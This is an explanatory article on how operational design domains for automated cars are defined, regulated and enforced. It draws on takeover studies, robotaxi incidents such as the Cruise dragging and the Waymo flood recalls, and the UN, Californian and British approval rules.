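| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, the transition demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, it must come at least 524 metres before the event.

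For an unplanned event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, which may be too late for the car to stop before the hazard. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead. At that speed, it enters the fog after 5.5 seconds, while the driver still has time to respond. If the driver does nothing and the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, it stops 324 metres inside the fog. The regulation allows the car to slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently throughout the wait, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops about 94 metres inside.

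In either case the system has to drive in fog for several seconds, even if fog is outside its ODD, because the regulation requires it to keep operating throughout the handover. Its makers therefore need evidence that it can cope for that long, or must set the written limit well short of the conditions in which it fails. A limit at the point where the cameras stop working would leave no time for a handover.

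The regulation also requires the car to stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder, an emergency lane or, failing that, its own lane. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. But the car can change lanes only if there is a gap in the traffic and the fault that caused the manoeuvre has not disabled the sensors it needs.

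UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, has kept amending it. According to a summary in UNECE's *UN R157* (2025), a supplement adopted in 2025 restricts lane changes and rewords the rules on restarting the engine. The summary mentions no change to the handover times or the braking figure. In September 2026, a working party supported another proposal, on safety management.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

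Takeover studies measure whether drivers can respond in the time they have. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 per cent.

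In one analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean was almost twice the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 guarantees.

Within a study, most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a system designed for the average driver would give some drivers too little time. Even rare slow responses matter in a large fleet. If 1 driver in 100 needs more than 10 seconds, and 100,000 cars each issue one transition demand a day, about 1,000 cars a day will begin a minimal risk manoeuvre on a motorway.

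*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, compared pairs of conditions within studies and looked for correlations across them. Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing something visual, such as reading. They were faster in urgent situations, after a previous takeover in the same experiment, and when the takeover request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. The mean and the spread of takeover times rose together, so a distraction that adds a little to the average probably adds more for the slowest drivers.

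*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies distractions by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. A film on the car's screen occupies mainly the eyes and ears, and Regulation 157 requires the car to switch it off. A game on a phone also occupies the hands, and the car cannot switch it off.

*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, a 2021 experiment, measured how much distraction delays drivers when they take over from the system. Drivers with nothing else to do put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds on average, and distracted drivers after 1.9 to 2.6. The time to bring the car back to a safe position rose from 4.16 seconds without a task to 4.74 for drivers who had been watching videos and 4.96 for those reading the news.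 At 130 km/h, a car travels 29 metres in the 0.8 seconds that reading the news added.

A fast takeover can still be a bad one if the driver takes control before looking back at the road. In a simulator study, *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, between 18 and 26 per cent of participants who had received no earlier warning did this, so for a moment neither the driver nor the system was monitoring the traffic. When the car first prompted participants to monitor the road, fewer than 2.6 per cent took control before looking.

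The United Nations rules partly address the problem. After a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel does not get control until the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. But a car can detect attention more easily than understanding. A driver who has looked at the road for half a second may still not have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

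Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that very short time limits lead to overreactions, while very long ones can make drivers less alert or lead them to dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer, but say this needs further research. A tailored interval would suit a driver holding a phone better than a fixed one, but it depends on predicting slow responses correctly.

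### Remote operators and lost connections

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so it contacts a remote worker. SAE International distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice, such as a path around a parked lorry, and the ADS still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A lost connection can be a problem in both, but it is more dangerous in remote driving because nobody is then controlling the car.

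Brettin and colleagues illustrate this with a construction site. The site is outside the ADS's ODD, so the ADS calls a remote operator, who guides the car between the barriers. Halfway through, the connection fails. That leaves only the ADS, which was not designed for construction sites, and nobody has shown that it can stop safely among the workers.

If the connection to a remote operator fails in a place the ADS cannot handle, such as the construction site, the ADS may not be an adequate backup. This makes it difficult to extend an ODD to such places through remote operation, although companies often present it as a way to do so. In places the ADS can handle, it does not need the operator.

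A simple backup would be to brake in a straight line whenever the connection drops. In an earlier simulation of an urban road with another car behind, Brettin and others found that this could be unsafe. If both cars brake equally hard and the second driver takes one second to react, the second car needs a gap of at least 14 metres at 50 km/h, but city drivers often leave less.

Brettin and colleagues propose a separate ODD for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, using a dedicated onboard system. In their example, the ADS can drive on a motorway in dry weather, and the backup system can also stop the car safely in rain, but neither can handle snow. The company could then use remote operators in the rain. It might get permission to run the service in summer, when snow is very unlikely, but not in winter.

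This is the same reasoning as in runtime assurance, with the remote operator as the unverified controller. The proposal also moves the safety requirement from the mobile network, whose masts and traffic the company doesn't control, to equipment in the car. Other approaches to remote operation choose routes by measuring where the signal is good. Brettin and colleagues think such measurements help keep the service running, but don't think any measurement can guarantee a connection.

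The proposal weakens the case for remote operation as a cheap solution. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the backup is in effect a Level 4 system, since it has to work without a human. To reach a safe place in the construction site, it must detect workers, barriers and other vehicles, which is much of what makes driving there difficult. Its task is still easier in that it has to drive for only a few seconds and can go slowly. The paper is a preprint that sets out a concept without testing it on a vehicle, and one of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars.

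### When stopping is dangerous

All of these fallbacks end with the car stopped, on the assumption that a stopped car is safer than a moving one. Three incidents in San Francisco show when that assumption fails.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the federal road safety agency the next month, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic. The California DMV found that the car moved about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath.

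Pulling over usually carries less risk than staying in a traffic lane, and it would have been reasonable if the software had inferred the collision correctly. Given the actual collision, the car should have stayed where it was. The crash was not an ODD exit, but it shows that a minimal risk manoeuvre depends on perception just as ordinary driving does. A car may also have to choose the manoeuvre just after an impact, when its information is least reliable.

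Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) recalls that in December 2025 a power cut in the city left traffic lights dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm the decision. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stayed in the road until they received a reply. Each stationary car was unlikely to crash, but together they blocked traffic in a city already short of working signals.

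The third incident closely resembles the case of the robotaxi in a cloudburst. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 a.m., but some cars were already in trouble. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five were stranded in flooded streets.

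One Waymo robotaxi stopped at the corner of Oak and Cole Streets in the least flooded lane, which other drivers needed. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports another disabled car blocking traffic on Bayshore Boulevard. A third car stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside. Infobae reports that Waymo's staff tried and failed for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

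The risk posed by a stopped car depends on where it stops. A car at a dry kerb is rarely a danger, but one that stops in an underpass while the water is rising may trap its passenger, and one that stops across a junction can delay an ambulance several streets away. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition refers only to the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in the underpass or across the junction could still satisfy it.

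Designers can reduce this problem by requiring the car to have a suitable stopping place within reach at all times. The robotaxi would then enter an underpass only if it predicts that it can leave on the other side, as it should at a busy junction. If heavy rain makes that uncertain, it should wait at the last good stopping place before the underpass. This rule would sometimes make the car stop when it could have driven through safely, but it would make the car less likely to stop in floodwater.

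### A whole fleet at once

A plan that works for one car can fail when every car needs it at the same time. A fleet of 500 robotaxis might have 20 remote assistants, each able to handle one request a minute. If every car needs help once an hour, about 8 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants can handle 20. If a power cut then darkens the traffic signals and all 500 cars request help at once, the last car waits 25 minutes. By then, the first cars have reached another dark signal and asked again.

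The cars in a city share the same weather, power grid and mobile network, and usually the same software. A condition outside the ODD can therefore affect all of them at once, as ice did with Flight 447's airspeed probes. Semafor reports another case from April 2026, when at least a hundred robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city. Estimates of how often a single car leaves its domain do not reveal this shared risk.

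An operator could hire more assistants, but few companies would pay for enough people to help every car at once. It is cheaper to reduce the number of cars that need help by keeping them in the depot, where they cannot block a flooded street. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on the Monday, five days after the November floods, because another storm was coming. The company said it wanted to help keep routes clear for emergency crews, though the pause left riders without the service in Thanksgiving week.

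An early pause requires a forecast, and nobody forecast the power cut. In sudden events like this, the cars must be able to cope by themselves, at least long enough to clear the junction and find a kerb. The ODD would then have to include dark traffic lights, with evidence that the cars can get past them without human help.

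## How approval rules use and enforce a declared domain

In many places, a public authority must approve the car or the service before robotaxis can operate, so the operator doesn't decide alone whether they must handle traffic lights that are out. The authority can set the operating conditions itself, or let the manufacturer declare them and require evidence that the car is safe under those conditions.

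### Conditions that the rule fixes

UN Regulation 157 follows the first model, since it sets both the road type and the top speed for automated lane-keeping systems. Every manufacturer faces the same outer limits, so the regulation can also require the same tests and the same 10-second handover for every car.

The weakness of this model is that the boundary changes only when governments agree to change it. Raising the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h took two years, so a manufacturer whose system was already safe at 80 km/h had to wait, and it could not have gained approval for city streets whatever evidence it presented. A manufacturer can still set a narrower boundary than the regulation does, as Mercedes-Benz did by limiting Drive Pilot to 95 km/h in Germany.

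Under the second model, one rule can cover a shuttle, a robotaxi and a lorry, because each manufacturer describes its own domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) takes this approach for fully automated vehicles and includes a section on driving at the boundaries of the domain. A 2026 amendment by the European Commission defines automated valet parking as parking within an ODD, with or without outside equipment such as markers and sensors. A car that relies on such equipment can end up outside its domain if a garage owner fails to repair a sensor.

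### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, share a technical core. Both cover features that perform the whole driving task within a defined ODD, including Level 3 features, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

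The rules contain few fixed tests. In minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail criteria. The general standard is that the automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

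The manufacturer has to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which covers the draft. The safety case also has to address links between conditions. The draft guidance referred to dependencies between "parameters", and the British research group WMG proposed "attributes and their respective values" instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The change matters for a car that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, because an inspector needs both speeds, not just a statement that speed depends on rain.

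At the boundary of the ODD, the rules distinguish features that rely on a human fallback from features that don't. Guidance that SAE International proposed in April 2026 clarifies that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place, within the traffic rules, after an ODD exit. The rules are less clear about a feature with a human fallback that leaves its domain too suddenly for a handover, as could happen when a car approaches a fog bank at 130 km/h. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that such a feature must then stop by itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). They want to avoid giving the car to a driver who is not ready.

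Manufacturers have to support their claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The robotaxi's manufacturer would have to disclose that the simulator's wet asphalt does not reflect headlights. But Britain has since pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, so two authorities could check the same requirement differently.

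Once cars are in service, manufacturers must report certain events, including a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for the stopped state at the end of a fallback. SAE International reads the text as not requiring a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a manufacturer would not have to report a robotaxi that stopped as planned in a flooded junction under this category, even though the car was supposed to aim for a safe place. In July, the drafting group removed wording about the chosen stopping place from the guidance. It will later consider cases in which the place contributed to a collision before the car had moved away.

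Regulators are also looking for warning signs that come before a crash. The European Commission tested several measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the large SHRP2 data set. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored highest of the reported measures, at 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. An operator could calculate such a measure separately for rain, darkness and each district, and might learn before anyone is hurt that a declared limit is too loose.

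Some of the work on domains is unfinished. The guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that it explains the requirements without adding obligations. Topics for a second phase, whose proposals are due by January 2029, include "ODD description" and the treatment of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan, which raised the issue of end-to-end systems, notes that they depend less on detailed maps but make it harder to find the cause of an accident.

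### Two agreements and two ways into law

News reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. In July 2026, electrive reported in *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* that they would take effect in about a month. AFP, in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, quoted a UNECE official who expected them to take effect in January 2027.

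UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will become law on about 30 January 2027 in every member country that has not opted out.

The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which does not involve mutual recognition. The June vote established the text, but the text binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. According to a Federal Register notice, each party begins its own adoption process after the vote, so the rules have no single effective date. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. China has said its national regulation will build on the draft with more detailed provisions. The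 American road safety agency, NHTSA, is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

Differences between countries' roads and traffic laws complicate mutual recognition. A French authority can check that a car is safe on motorways in light rain, but Japanese motorways have different signs, markings and traffic laws, so the target operational domain is different there even if the written ODD is the same. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) examines mismatches between vehicle approval and other regulations and proposes an approach in which the ODD is central.

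### Permits in California and authorisations in Great Britain

In California, the manufacturer proposes the operating conditions and the state's DMV writes them into a permit. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The rules in force when it approved Drive Pilot required a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles could not operate autonomously outside the disclosed domain, and to explain how a vehicle would react if it ended up outside anyway. To add roads or raise the domain's speed limit, the manufacturer had to apply again and wait for approval. The DMV has since revised its rules, most recently in early 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the latest changes.

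A permit also lets the state act quickly. In October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits without having to show that the car had left its domain.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the domain part of the legal definition of "self-driving". A vehicle meets the definition if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances, which its authorisation specifies. The government can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act is not yet fully in operation. In June 2026, the UK government was still consulting on the safety standard that vehicles must meet, through its *Automated Vehicles Statement of Safety Principles* (2026).

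| | Regulation 157 | California | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the conditions | UN member countries | The manufacturer | The applicant |
| Where they appear | In the regulation | In the permit | In the authorisation |
| How to widen them | Amend the regulation | Apply to the DMV | Ask the government to vary the authorisation |

British law also connects the domain to criminal responsibility. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for how the car drives. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, whose work led to the Act, considered whether this person should have to react to an obvious problem, such as a burst tyre, when the car has not issued a transition demand (a request to take over). They concluded that the person should not. If a car fails to detect that it has left its domain and issues no demand,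 the blame therefore does not pass to the person in the driver's seat, who was entitled to be reading. French traffic law requires the system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they soon won't, according to DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022).

### Limits in the owner's manual

These rules apply to systems that drive by themselves. For Level 2 driver assistance, the domain may appear only as a warning in the manual. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, has examined what happens when drivers ignore such warnings.

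On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla intended the steering feature for limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps. This highway had ordinary junctions, but the driver could still use Autopilot there. In its 2017 report, the NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, which Autopilot's design had allowed him to use in ways that Tesla warned against. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA find a way to verify that carmakers do so.

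On 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died, as had happened in an earlier Florida crash. The NTSB's report listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit the system to its intended conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking such limits. Tesla replied that domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

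That answer agrees with SAE International's scheme for Level 2. But the scheme only defines who is responsible for judging the conditions, and the two crashes are evidence that some drivers judge them badly. Enforcement would also have been fairly easy here, because road type is on the map and a car can check it before the feature switches on, whereas a car may not recognise thick fog until it has driven into it. Two fair objections to strict enforcement are that assistance might prevent some crashes outside its intended roads, and that switching it off while the car is moving could surprise the driver. Preventing the feature from switching on in the first place avoids the second problem.

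In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine the feature to those highways, although the NTSB had recommended doing so six years earlier. In April 2024, after more crashes, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

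UN Regulation 171, a separate rule for driver assistance, uses the term "system boundaries". Under this regulation, the driver remains responsible because the system does not completely take over the driving task, and the assistance must not adversely affect safety or the driver's control.

### Narrow domains and vague ones

The strongest reason to let manufacturers declare a domain is that approval requirements can then match what a vehicle does. A shuttle that runs on two kilometres of private road in Arizona should not have to prove it can drive in snow, and a robotaxi should not have to wait for governments to agree on a speed limit for every city street. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle licensing authorities, supported the draft UN rules because they set performance-based requirements instead of prescriptive ones.

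A manufacturer could use the domain description to shed responsibility. For example, if a robotaxi's makers exclude any rain above 1 mm/h, they could argue that their safety claim never covered a crash in ordinary rain, because it happened outside the domain.

Declaring a narrow domain is less of a loophole if the rules also make the manufacturer responsible for leaving the domain safely. Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 leaves its domain 40 times a year because the rain limit is so low, and one exit in 1,000 ends in a dangerous stop. That makes 20 dangerous stops a year. With a wider domain and only 5 exits per car, there would be 2 or 3, provided the cars can handle the extra rain. An authority could therefore ask how often a vehicle will leave its domain in the city where it will operate, and reject a domain that is too narrow. Level 2 systems lack the safeguard of manufacturer responsibility,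 because the manufacturer can leave the exit to the driver.

Vague limits, such as the catch-all weather exclusion in California's approval of Drive Pilot, are harder to enforce. An authority can insist on measurable limits, but it also needs a record of conditions at the time of a crash and of when the system detected that it had left its domain. In a paper submitted to the UN group in September 2026, Britain asked what cars should record after an ODD exit and offered three possible answers for features that don't rely on a human fallback. Until the group chooses one, an investigator may have to depend on whatever data the manufacturer decided to keep.

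## Missing conditions, changing conditions and the expansion of a domain

An authority approves a domain based on what the manufacturer knows at the time. Once the cars are in service, engineers may discover that a condition they never listed affects safety. A listed condition may become more common or take a new form, as when a city starts marking roadworks with a different kind of barrier. The operator may also want to enlarge the domain, for example by adding motorways. A company therefore has to look for missing conditions, keep measuring the listed ones, and gather new evidence before enlarging the domain.

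### Conditions that developers forget

NHTSA's 2017 guidance on automated driving described a domain by its road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, report that in their experience the "other" constraints are numerous and hard to list without having worked on such vehicles. Their examples include:

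| Area | Conditions that a short description leaves out |
|---|---|
| Road surface | Slope, camber and friction, which can change within a short distance |
| Interference with sensors | Glare, vibration, electromagnetic noise |
| Traffic rules | Lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation |
| Regional differences | Blue stop signs, traffic lights mounted horizontally |
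| Information | The age of the map, delays in the data connection |

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, gives the example of Canton Avenue, a street less than four miles from the centre of Pittsburgh. It is partly cobbled and so steep that cars sometimes slide backwards down it in winter. A company that defines its domain by drawing a circle around the city includes this street, perhaps without noticing.

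An omission from the domain is hard to detect later because so much other work depends on the same list of conditions. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people write the domain from their own understanding of which variations matter, and that the domain then shapes data collection, testing and deployment. If the list omits steep cobbles, the training recordings, the coverage score and the runtime monitor will probably omit them too.

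Koopman and Fratrik, who call their own list "almost certainly incomplete", also warn against dismissing a combination of conditions as unlikely. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, so something that happens on one trip in a million will happen to its fleet about every two weeks.

### The heavy-tail argument

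Engineers can add each new surprise to the list and fix the software. Whether this makes the cars much safer depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
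| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

With many kinds, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make almost no difference. If each kind turns up once in *T* miles on average, the share that engineers have still not met after *m* miles is

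unseen share = exp(−*m*/*T*)

Halving the rate of surprises in the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise would require driving 69 billion miles. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events together make up a large share of the total.

The two worlds look the same at first but become easier to tell apart as the miles accumulate. By May 2026, Waymo had driven 170 million miles without a human driver. Driving that far would reveal 82 per cent of the surprises in the world with few kinds and 0.17 per cent in the other, so the rate of new surprises would have fallen sharply in the first and hardly at all in the second. Good–Turing estimation uses similar evidence, the number of kinds seen only once.

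Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the world with many kinds of surprise, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise, but making a car slow down for any object it doesn't recognise may deal with thousands of kinds. Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends inferring whole classes of unusual situations from recorded ones, and building cars that can detect when they have encountered a surprise.

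The assumption can also be too generous, because some fixes fail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring and updated its software that autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

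In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to train out of end-to-end systems, though he labels this speculation. He doubts that companies will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future and expects them to depend on remote assistants instead. Remote assistance works only if the car can detect when it needs help, but learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

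### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted. FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, almost its whole fleet.

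Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" on the same day. It used weather-related controls and new maps to keep cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, when NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing it.

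The filing does not include the domain that applied before 20 April, so it is unclear whether this was a gap in the domain or a failure inside it. Flooding had been foreseen, since Koopman and Fratrik had listed floods seven years earlier and the car's software could recognise one. The car's response was defective whether or not the domain included flooded lanes. If it did, the car drove badly in a condition it was supposed to handle. If it did not, the car detected that it had left the domain but failed to reach a minimal risk condition.

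I would not stop there, though, because the interim remedy changed the domain and left the response alone.

Waymo kept its cars off certain roads at certain times, which it would not have needed to do if it had trusted them to stop. The old limits were therefore too wide for the system as it was. The problem was probably both a faulty response and a domain that depended on that response working.

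Stopping at all standing water would not be a good fix either. FOX 7 Austin reports that in early May a Waymo car blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through easily. The danger depends on how deep the water is and how fast it is moving, which a camera cannot easily measure. Weather limits avoid that difficulty, but they also close passable roads and don't cover flooding from a burst water main on a dry day. They can also come too late, as they did for the cars stranded in San Francisco that November.

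### From unknown to known scenarios

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the design cannot cope with the situation. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, summarise an early draft, which sorts scenarios into four groups. For the robotaxi, they might contain:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry street that the car handles in tests | A flooded lane that the car enters in tests |
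| Unknown | A street parade that the car would handle | Soap foam that would hide the kerb from its sensors |

Examples for the bottom row can be given only with hindsight. Engineers search for unknown unsafe scenarios by analysing how the sensors and software could fail, by testing, and by watching cars in service. Once they find one, they can improve the system until it handles the scenario, or change the domain so that the car rarely encounters it. Then they test again and estimate whether the risk from scenarios still unknown is low enough.

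Waymo took the second course in its interim remedy. A flooded fast road remained an unsafe scenario, but the cars were less likely to reach one. The scenario may already have been known before 20 April, since a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* describes the event as the second recent case of a Waymo car struggling with flooding in San Antonio.

Field monitoring is more useful when engineers decide in advance which results would disprove their assumptions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) links parts of a safety case to safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Suppose the robotaxi's safety case assumes that each car leaves its domain at most 5 times a year. If a fleet of 500 cars records 600 exits in a month, that is about 14 per car per year. The assumption is false even if nobody was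 hurt, and the company has to revise the domain, the car or the argument.

### When listed conditions change

Shakeri notes that the operational domain can change over time. If a city doubles its roadworks, the robotaxi may be as safe as before at each site, but it will have about twice as many accidents at roadworks. The company can correct its risk estimate by counting how often its cars encounter roadworks.

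A change of form is harder to notice. If the city replaces its traffic cones with thin flexible posts, the domain description still lists "roadworks" and the count stays the same, but the detector may never have learned to recognise the posts. The old test results no longer apply, so the company needs new ones.

Accident counts reveal such changes slowly. If a fleet normally has 10 near misses a month at roadworks, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3 per cent of months, so a month with 20 is a strong warning. If it normally has one, chance would produce two or more in 26 per cent of months. For rare events, engineers need to look for earlier signs, such as a drop in the detector's confidence scores near roadworks.

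The car can change too. Waymo's school-bus recall covered only software released on or after 20 August 2025, so an update had apparently introduced the fault. Although school buses had not changed, evidence about the earlier software no longer applied to the new version.

### Why approvals do not add up

Suppose the robotaxi is approved for rain by day and for dry nights, and the company wants to add rain at night. Its pedestrian detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians on dry days, 0.3 per cent in rain by day and 0.4 per cent on dry nights. If the threefold increase from rain and the fourfold increase from darkness simply multiplied, the miss rate for rain at night would be 1.2 per cent. The true rate might be 5 per cent, because headlights reflecting off wet asphalt can make pedestrians harder to detect. The existing tests could not have revealed this problem, since it occurs only when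 it is both wet and dark.

Expanding a domain to include darkness adds a night-time version of every daytime combination of conditions. Some dangerous combinations consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car could recognise people, poles and stop signs perfectly and still confuse these two situations.

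### Micro-ODDs

One way to keep an expanding domain manageable is to divide it into small regions, called micro-ODDs, and make a separate safety argument for each. Koopman, Osyk and Weast proposed this for the distance that a car must keep from the vehicle in front. If both vehicles travel at speed *v*, the front one brakes at up to *B*, and the car behind responds after *t* seconds and brakes at no less than *b*, a simplified version of their starting formula is

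gap = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

Take a speed of 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and a front vehicle that can brake at 9 metres per second squared:

| Road surface | Minimum braking of the car behind | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 38 m |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 188 m |

In the last row, the front vehicle can still brake hard because it may already have reached a gritted stretch. With a single domain that included ice, the car would have to leave a gap of 188 metres even on a dry summer day, and other drivers would constantly move into it. With three micro-ODDs, the car can leave 21 metres on a dry road and still have a proof for each surface.

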